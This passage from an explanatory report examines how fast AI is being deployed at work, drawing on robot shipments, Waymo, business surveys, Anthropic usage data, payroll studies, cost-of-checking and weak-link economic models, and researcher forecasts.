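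The number of robots doing such work is uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, but many went to laboratories, schools and shows, or to sites where people operate them to collect training data. Probably only a small fraction were in paid production. Even the full 13,000 is about 2% of the number of ordinary industrial robots installed in a year, so humanoids were a long way from routine deployment.

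### What carries over to office work

A software company can offer a new office agent to all its customers on the day it is ready, because the agent needs no vehicle, gripper or fence. Waymo has to buy and equip another car before it can serve more people at rush hour, so the years it needs to build up its fleet are weak evidence of how quickly agents will spread through offices.

Correcting mistakes may not be so much faster, though. Waymo's software is also easy to copy, and its June update reached the whole fleet in two weeks, but it took until October to discover that the update wasn't good enough. A car in a closed lane is easy to see, but if an agent books an unusual invoice to the wrong account, nobody may notice until the audit. By then, the agent may have made the same mistake for every company that uses it. Correction should be quick for tasks that are easy to check, but could be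 slower than in driving for tasks that need judgement.

A clerk can check an AI agent's payment before it goes out, but nobody can approve a driverless car's left turn in the middle of a junction. Cars therefore had to be very reliable before the public could use them without a driver, while an office agent can be useful much earlier. The history of driverless cars applies more closely to office work that nobody checks. For such work, employers could follow Waymo's example by starting with a few well-understood kinds of case and sending the rest to a person.

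Driving is also simpler than office work in that a trip has a destination, and everyone can agree on whether the car got there. In an office, even the goal can be unclear, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Radiology is a better comparison for such jobs, because most of a radiologist's time goes to tasks other than the one AI learned first.

These three cases can't establish a typical delay for AI. Driverless cars and radiology are famous largely because forecasts about them failed, so they make the usual delay look longer than it is. The average delay would be much shorter if the list also included machine translation and chatbots, which people adopted quickly despite their errors.

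## Surveys and usage data on deployment

Government surveys ask a sample of all businesses about AI, so they are a better guide to ordinary firms than a few famous cases. In autumn 2026 about a quarter of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI. The share was above half in payment records and near 90% in a consultancy's survey. All three figures can be right because they count different things, but none measures how much of the work AI does.

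### What American firms report

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the Bureau widened it to "any of its business functions". Firms that only draft emails with AI now count. The measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to about 18% after the change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*), so the surge in a chart that joins the two series comes mostly from the new wording.

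The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The new wording doesn't seem to have affected the answers much. The share was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's data.

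Between the two changes, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Firms had predicted this fairly well. In the winter, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and 20 to 22% were using it from May to July. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 were also about right, so such plans seem to be a decent guide to AI use six months ahead.

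The differences between industries are large. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives these rates for the spring:

| Sector | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Information, which includes software and publishing | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| All sectors | 19.8% |
| Retail trade | about 14% |

Agriculture, transportation and construction were among the sectors with the lowest AI use in the winter, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. In the latest survey, health care was slightly above the national rate, at 25.3%. By early October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

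*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer questionnaire that the Bureau ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Two thirds of all firms using AI did so only to assist with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

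Only about 10% of the businesses answered that questionnaire. If AI users are more willing than others to answer, the true rates of AI use are lower than the reported ones. The trend should still be roughly right as long as that difference in willingness doesn't change.

### Europe

The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports figures from the EU's statistics agency showing that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Adoption varied more between EU countries than between American industries. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) lists Denmark at 42.0% and Romania at 5.2%.

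The share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Real estate came second among industries, at 45%. The figures come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The American rate in those months was 18 to 20%, but the two governments used different methods and the American question covers only the past two weeks, so the gap doesn't show that British firms are far ahead.

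### Why other sources give higher rates

Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, counts a business as an AI user in any month it pays for an AI product. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). The Ramp and McKinsey rates below are from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

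| Source | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% of firms |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26, larger firms counting for more | The same | 32%, against 18% unweighted |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% of its sample |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |
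| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents |

Part of the gap comes from how much firms of different sizes count in each survey. Suppose one firm with 500 employees uses AI and nine firms with five employees each don't. The firm using AI is 10% of the firms but employs 92% of the workers. Most American firms are small, so the Census Bureau's main figure reflects small businesses more than the typical employee's workplace. McKinsey's sample leans towards large employers, since 36% of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

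Ramp's sample is businesses that use its services, which are probably quicker than most to try new software. Its method also counts one cheap subscription the same as a contract for a thousand employees. But the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that it misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's ranking of industries is similar to the Census Bureau's, with information first and finance close behind, except that manufacturing is third in Ramp's.

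Workers may use AI even when their firm has not formally adopted it. In the Census Bureau's winter questionnaire, 23% of firms had workers who used AI for their tasks, while 18% used it in a business function. Surveys of workers measure such use directly, but their results depend on what each person thinks of as AI. In the worker survey described in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), use was highest in finance and professional services and had grown fastest in manufacturing.

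### What people ask Claude to do

Usage logs show which tasks people bring to AI. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic takes a large sample of conversations with its Claude models and has a model match each one to the most similar O*NET task. The model finds the task by working down a tree of increasingly specific categories. To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers see only totals.

Claude also sorts the conversations by how the person works with it. A conversation counts as delegation (Anthropic's term is "automation") if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only passes back corrections. It counts as collaboration ("augmentation") if the user develops the work with Claude, has Claude check it, or asks for an explanation. The figures below come from Anthropic's January and March 2026 reports, except the last collaboration figure,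 which comes from PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

| | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks, API | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Collaboration, Claude.ai | 56% | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| Delegation, Claude.ai | 41% | 49% | 45% | – |

Claude.ai is a chat service, and companies use the API to build Claude into their own software. Use of both is heavily concentrated in certain tasks. In November 2025, more than 3,000 tasks appeared on Claude.ai, but fixing software errors alone made up 6% of conversations there and 10% of API records.

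The drop to 19% in February came mostly from shifts among existing uses rather than a spread to new kinds of work. Programmers had moved from the chat service to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic runs through the API. Coursework also fell, partly because of student holidays, while personal questions rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Almost none of the tasks were new to the index. In about 49% of occupations, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared at some point, and that share barely changed between November and February.

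There is no steady move towards delegation on the chat service either. But people who want to delegate may use another product, and data from the chat service alone would miss them. In August 2025, 77% of business use through the API was delegation, according to Anthropic. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produced the same kinds of output in different products. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

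Delegation in this sense also includes work that the person checks afterward, such as a translation they request and then read line by line.

For the June report, Anthropic linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. They thought AI could do more of their work than the logs for their occupations suggested. Respondents most often said that AI would never be able to do work that needs judgement and a grasp of the context. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. This fits the idea that rare cases hold AI back, since experienced workers have met more of them, but these workers may also give lower estimates because they have more invested in their careers. The sample is also far from typical. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of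 American workers, and only 12% were women.

### The Open Source Economic Index

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in June with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT. An AI model picked out 789,768 work-related conversations and summarised each request. Software then found the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning to each summary, and another model removed poor matches.

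The most overrepresented fields in WildChat, including finance, computing and the arts, were similar to those in Anthropic's data, and legal work was low in both. But only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first report. WildChat has far fewer conversations than Anthropic's data, so many rare tasks may be missing by chance. Somerstep and colleagues lowered the number of conversations a task needed to be counted, but there is no way to know whether that was enough. Many of the conversations are also with old models such as GPT-3.5.

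Matching conversations to occupational tasks can attribute AI use to the wrong occupation. Protective services, the group that includes police and guards, ranked surprisingly high because O*NET lists translation among its tasks, though most of the people asking for translations were presumably not police officers. Anthropic's index has the same limitation, since a conversation that matches a lawyer's task may come from a tenant in a dispute with a landlord.

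Somerstep and colleagues then tested whether an agent could do the kind of work they had observed. They generated almost 5,000 scenarios in nine occupations, each with a request, a set of software tools and a list of the correct tool calls. The agent, built on the open model Kimi-k2.5, averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right overall steps but got about 60% of the required tool calls right. At that rate, if a job needed three calls and the errors were independent, all three would be right about a fifth of the time. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of the workflow, but its tool calls got worse and more of its statements lacked support.

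This is a nice idea for connecting use with ability, but the results are weak evidence about either. Kimi wrote the scenarios, played the user and simulated the tools, and an AI judge graded the work. Kimi was also well behind the best models of late 2026.

### What logs from one provider miss

A single AI company's usage logs change when its customers change. According to Ramp's figures, Anthropic gained paying businesses rapidly in 2026 and overtook OpenAI. If the new customers do more office work than the old ones, office work will make up a larger share of Claude's logs even if nobody has changed how they work.

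The share of conversations doesn't measure the share of working hours, because a coding session that lasts all afternoon and a question about a spelling can each count once. The logs also end when the user leaves, so they can't show whether the answer was used. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses ChatGPT data to compare workers by job function and seniority, which Anthropic has to guess from the tasks. Nobody outside the companies can combine the logs of all the main providers, so the share of an occupation's work that goes through AI remains unknown.

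### Employment and productivity

If AI had taken over much of the work, the effect should appear in payroll data. The most worrying evidence that it has comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's index showed people delegating work to AI more than collaborating with it.

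Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They asked 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

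These results conflict less than they seem to. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, losing 13% of them lowers its total employment by only 1.3%. The Danish comparison also follows people who had jobs, so it can easily miss graduates whom nobody hired. Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer people. In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 client companies also described reduced hiring but few layoffs.

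Whether AI caused the American fall is less clear. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and those cuts would also hurt young programmers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, but that doesn't rule out a shock that hit only its junior programmers. Differences between the Danish and American labour markets may matter too. The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the first ADP analysis in mid-2025, so both predate the agents that now do much of the coding.

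Newer surveys still find little overall effect on employment. Last winter the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% said it hadn't changed. The shares were nearly the same two years earlier. In that earlier survey, 5.4% reported an effect when only about 5% of firms used AI, so the percentages probably refer to firms that use it. If so, fewer than one in 200 of all firms had cut jobs because of AI.

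These answers don't contradict the payroll data, because an employer who leaves a junior post empty may not think of that as an effect of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that job cuts were more common in firms that had built AI into many functions and invested in changing their operations. After accounting for those factors, it found no significant link between cuts and workers' own use of AI for their tasks. This is a correlation, and firms already planning to shrink may be the ones that reorganise.

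In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Their own limited use may explain some of this, since they averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI. Even if AI doubled their output during that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

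By contrast, 86% of the respondents in Anthropic's June survey reported working faster. They are keen users judging their own speed, and METR's trial with programmers showed that such judgments can be badly wrong. Better evidence of large gains comes from single workplaces. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-service agents resolve 15% more problems per hour. Even real gains like this can disappear in a national average when most firms don't use AI, or use it for an hour or two a week.

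### Which industries have reached routine use

AI might count as being in routine use in an industry once half of the firms use it, half of the working hours involve it, or it produces half of the output without a person checking each item. Very few industries meet any of these tests.

| Industry | Half of firms | Half of hours | Half of output unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Only among very large firms | No sign of it | No sign of it |
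| Finance and professional services | Only among very large firms | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Health care | No, about a quarter | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Retail, construction, transportation, agriculture | No | No sign of it | Only in pockets, such as Waymo's service areas |

The first column uses the Census Bureau's figures, in which 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI last winter. Smaller firms in those industries have since had most of a year to catch up, and payment data would put more of them above the threshold. Industries that mostly do physical work are much further from it.

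No survey directly measures the share of work hours that AI has taken over, so this estimate is rough. Firms where workers use AI for their tasks employed about 41% of American workers last winter. Even if AI had taken over a tenth of the hours in those firms, that would be only about 4% of all American work hours. AI developers are far ahead of everyone else, but Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, well short of half.

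AI output that nobody checks is the hardest to measure. Among office jobs, customer service probably comes closest to running without human review, since automated support for billing and payments is common in Anthropic's API data, but it is one function spread over many industries. Software companies may be moving toward unchecked output without having decided to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

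## Economic arguments on the lag between ability and deployment

An employer who wants someone to read everything an agent produces has to pay for that person's time. This cost helps explain why AI can be worth using long before it can replace anyone. The gap may last years even if firms adopt AI as soon as it is profitable.

### When checking pays

Suppose a person does a task for $100. An AI attempt costs $5 and checking it costs $20. If the attempt is wrong, a person repairs it for $100. With p as the AI's chance of success, AI with checking is cheaper than a person when

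5 + 20 + 100 × (1 − p) < 100

which is true once p is above 25%. Now suppose that nobody checks, and that an unnoticed mistake costs $5,000. The condition becomes

5 + 5,000 × (1 − p) < 100

and p has to be above 98.1%.

| AI's success rate | Person | AI with checking | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 | $100 | $3,755 |
| 50% | $100 | $75 | $2,505 |
| 90% | $100 | $35 | $505 |
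| 99% | $100 | $26 | $55 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $25 | $10 |

At a 99% success rate, AI is cheaper than a person even if nobody checks its work, but checking saves money until the rate exceeds 99.6%. If the AI fails at a constant rate per minute of work and its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, going from 25% to 99.6% on the same task takes about two and a half years. On METR's curve, it takes a little over three years. Both estimates include only the time the AI takes to improve, and slow adoption by employers would add to the delay.

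The example assumes that the check catches every mistake. If it catches only nine in ten, the AI has to succeed 87% of the time, instead of 25%, before AI with checking is cheaper than a person. People also make unnoticed mistakes, which lowers the success rate that unchecked AI needs. If the person gets one task in a hundred wrong, and each mistake costs the same $5,000, that rate falls from 98.1% to 97.1%.

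Checkers can also trust an AI too much. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check another's summaries of company accounts, and 30% of the summaries contained a wrong figure. When the checker was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the summaries went out with a wrong figure. The test used only 40 summaries and an AI checker, so the result may not carry over to people.

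*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar cost formula to OpenAI's test of professional tasks. GPT-5 produced an attempt about 90 times as fast as an expert did the task. But an expert who reviewed one attempt, and redid the task if it wasn't good enough, would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working without AI. With GPT-4o, the expert would be slower than without AI.

Better models raise that figure, but Lijo calculates that even a perfect model could make the work at most about 3.7 times as fast, because reviewing takes about 109 minutes, compared with the 404 an expert would need for the whole task. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the experts 83% of the time. If every win or tie is good enough to use, and the model takes as long as GPT-5 did, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

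The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts found such errors in about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or at most 2% of all its work. The average task was worth $398, so at a 2% rate, using the model unchecked would lose money if a catastrophic error cost more than about $20,000 on average.

### The last mile

The $5 price of an attempt leaves out what a firm spends on fitting the AI to its own work. Researchers at MIT estimated this "last-mile" cost for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work, so automating the checks could save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a vision system built for the job. A big industrial bakery could spread the same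 cost over many more loaves.

One study found that AI could technically do 80% of vision tasks across the American economy, but that only 23%, measured by workers' pay, were worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Most of the obstacle was the small scale of each firm, since the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88% if suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices.

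In a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) considered firms that could automate part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to stop short of perfect accuracy and have people do the rest. They found that firms acting on their own would automate about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, and would mostly do so partially. They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than just a stage on the way to full automation.

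General-purpose models should remove much of the last-mile cost. A custom system that costs the bakery $100,000 and lasts five years would cost $20,000 a year to save $14,000. A general model that needs only $5,000 of setup over the same period would save the bakery a net amount of about $13,000 a year before running costs. AEI, an American think tank, cites Daniel Gross's research on tractors as a precedent. Manufacturers first built tractors for narrow uses, and tractors became common across American farming only once they were both versatile and affordable.

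Brookings replies that general vision models already existed and firms still had to customise them. But that usually meant further training on labelled images, whereas a manager can customise a current model with written instructions and a few examples. So the 23% and 11% estimates are probably too low for the models of late 2026. We don't know by how much, because nobody has repeated the calculation with these models.

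A general model still needs access to the firm's records and has to follow its house rules. The firm also has to find out how often the model fails on the firm's work before it can safely stop checking the results. Lijo notes that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some level q, a firm needs about 3 ÷ q checks in a row without a mistake. In the $100 example, dropping the check saves money only if fewer than 0.41% of results are wrong, so the firm needs about 730 clean checks. That takes about three weeks at 1,000 such tasks a month, but six years at ten a month, and the count would have to restart with each new model long before it reached 730. A supplier could pool the checks of many small firms, but only if their tasks are similar enough.

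### Weak links

Some jobs are only as good as their worst step. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer introduced it in 1993. If a job has n steps and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that the whole job comes out right is

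P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the task has about a 60% chance of success. If one step succeeds only half the time, the task's chance of success is at most 50%, however reliable the other nine steps are.

If AI is weak at one step of a ten-step task, an employer can give that step to a person, but that person's time limits how much gets done. When each step takes a person an hour, and AI does the other nine instantly with no need for checking, the person can finish one task an hour instead of one every ten hours.

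| Steps AI does | Human hours per job | Jobs per human hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times |
| 10 | 0 | no limit from human time |

If a project has ten one-hour steps, automating the first five only doubles output, while automating the last one removes the limit that human time places on output. The remaining human work also becomes more valuable, because once AI does nine steps, an hour of a person's time completes a whole project instead of a tenth of one. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that workers' income can rise for this reason while AI takes over part of their job. It also argues that estimates based on the average exposure of a job's tasks exaggerate how many workers AI will displace. However, if customers don't want ten times as many projects, the employer needs fewer people, and those who keep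 their jobs may gain at the expense of those who don't.

The order of the steps matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row and has a person check only the final result. In one example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Taken alone, each of the first two steps takes less working time if a person does it. But giving all three to AI and retrying until the result passes takes 15.6 units of working time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever of the two takes less time on it. This is because the retries take less time than doing the first two steps by hand.

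Checking only the final result of a chain of AI steps works if that check reveals earlier mistakes, which is easier for a program than for a legal opinion. When it does, firms may change little for years and then hand over a whole run of steps at once, because a small gain in reliability has made a longer chain worthwhile. The model also predicts that firms will use AI less when the steps it can do are scattered among steps it can't. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in documented business processes, although their data can't prove that the scattering caused it.

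Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. In a simple version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task becomes unlimited.

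A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at around 2% a year. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it free and unlimited would add only about 2% to output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and output rises by 19%. In the ten-step example, automating half the work doubled output, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Jones offers the 19% only as an illustration.

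Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity would not have happened. Faster machines would have raised productivity only a little if the set of automated tasks had stayed fixed, as the weak-link model predicts. But Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they themselves call "heroic".

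According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do mainly because of weak links. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, so people who accept the weak-link model can still disagree about growth if they expect automation at different times. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects much faster growth than Jones does because it expects earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that even if AI eventually automates everything, it automates the last tasks slowly. For example,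 if the share of tasks left to people fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 10% after ten years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%.

Firms can sometimes remove a weak link without automating it. For example, a clerk no longer needs to phone suppliers about mismatched invoices if the two companies' software matches the order details beforehand. Such changes would bring the gains sooner, but the reorganisation they require tends to be slow.

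### How quickly ability turns into use

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, divides the debate about AI and jobs into three camps and two disputes.

| Camp | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | How strongly AI will create new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderately |
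| Excited | Members disagree | Strongly |

Members of the excited camp agree about jobs but not about speed, so the camp is not a midpoint between the other two. Someone can expect AI to take over most current tasks within five years and still expect plenty of new work for people. The dispute between the alarmed and the patient matters more for forecasting deployment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the view that AI's deployment will lag behind its abilities. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a new species. Narayanan's slides on the essay separate the invention of a method from its use in products, its early adoption and society's adaptation to it. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. Factories took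 more than forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Similarly, a hospital or bank that wants to use AI has to settle who is liable for its mistakes, connect it to old computer systems and retrain staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, test this view on the profession where AI is most advanced. Leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say that AI writes almost all their code, yet the companies still employ them. This is good evidence that writing code was only one step in the job, but weaker evidence about the future, since AI may learn the other steps too.

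Some of the patient camp's other evidence is now out of date. In April, Tawil cited low scores on the Remote Labor Index as a sign of AI's limits, but the best score had risen about tenfold by November. This increase weakens the claim that AI won't be able to do complex projects for at least a decade, but it doesn't affect the argument about slow organisations.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that a break such as AI rapidly improving itself could make the framework wrong, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Clearer evidence against his view would be ordinary insurers, law firms and accountants letting agents do whole jobs unchecked within a year or two of models becoming able to do them. More firms using AI for some tasks wouldn't be evidence against it, because his account allows for quick early adoption.

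People who expect broad automation within five to ten years can accept the history of electricity but deny that it applies to AI. Factories had to change because an electric motor couldn't do a worker's job. An AI that could fully replace a remote worker would read the same emails, use the same software and take instructions from the same manager, so a company could use it without changing much else. It could work all night, and once one copy had learned the job, the company could run a thousand. Firms that moved slowly would face competition from new ones built around AI.

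Weak links also support this argument, because if AI covers the last steps as well as the first nine tenths, the human bottleneck disappears and the gains come all at once. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI can cover the full range of human ability. To achieve this, the blogger proposes paying people to let developers record them doing a task, then training on the recordings. That should work well for common tasks but is less promising for rare cases, which seldom turn up in recordings.

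A replacement also needs more than ability. A law may require a licensed doctor's signature, and a new employee, human or AI, needs time to learn how the company works and to earn its trust. Tawil cites an experiment in which randomly chosen start-ups trained to use AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This supports the idea that firms built around AI can outcompete the rest, but it also suggests that access to the tools wasn't enough and the start-ups had to learn how to organise their work around them.

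Slow adoption so far is weak evidence against the replacement-worker argument, because no AI can yet fill a whole remote job. Both sides would expect most firms to be cautious with the agents of 2026. The argument can be tested once agents can fill such jobs. It is wrong if employers who can get these agents at a low price still keep most of the staff in those jobs for five years or more.

Others take a middle position, expecting AI's abilities to grow quickly but its wider effects to come more slowly. Jones, for example, thinks AI may be the most transformative technology of the era but that weak links will hold back growth for a decade or two. Li and colleagues also fit here because they expect partial automation to last a long time. The best argument for this position is that as AI takes over more of a job, the last few points of accuracy cost more and the remaining human steps become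 more valuable, so people keep a smaller but better-paid part of the job. Falling pay for that part would count against this view, particularly if firms also stopped checking AI's work soon after they began using it.

Tawil adds that the camps could each be right at different times, with years of slow adoption followed by an abrupt change once a breakthrough removes the main bottleneck. A forecaster who extrapolates linearly from the slow years would miss that change, much as a forecaster who extrapolated from Waymo's fastest years was wrong about the years that followed.

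## Forecasts and how earlier ones have fared

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about every task, and by 2116 when it was about every occupation. Newer forecasts also differ by decades. Some concern different events, but forecasters also disagree about nearly the same event, and few of their earlier forecasts have reached their target dates.

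### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each person answered only some of the questions. 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

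In all three waves of the survey, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation was more than sixty years away from the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close together, because a machine that does every task that well should be able to do every occupation too. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents.

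| Wave | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the occupation question were first asked for dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of what makes those jobs difficult, including rare cases that people may overlook when they read the word "task". Only people who got the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, despite being told not to.

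Another change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the chance of reaching a milestone within a set number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For the task question, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The 13-year shift since the 2022 wave is probably real, though, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years implied by that wave's combined forecast.

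AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published a newer round of its survey of researchers. The 2023 answers predate reasoning models and today's agents, so they are more useful for checking how accurate the forecasts were than for learning what researchers think now.

### The expert panel's AGI question

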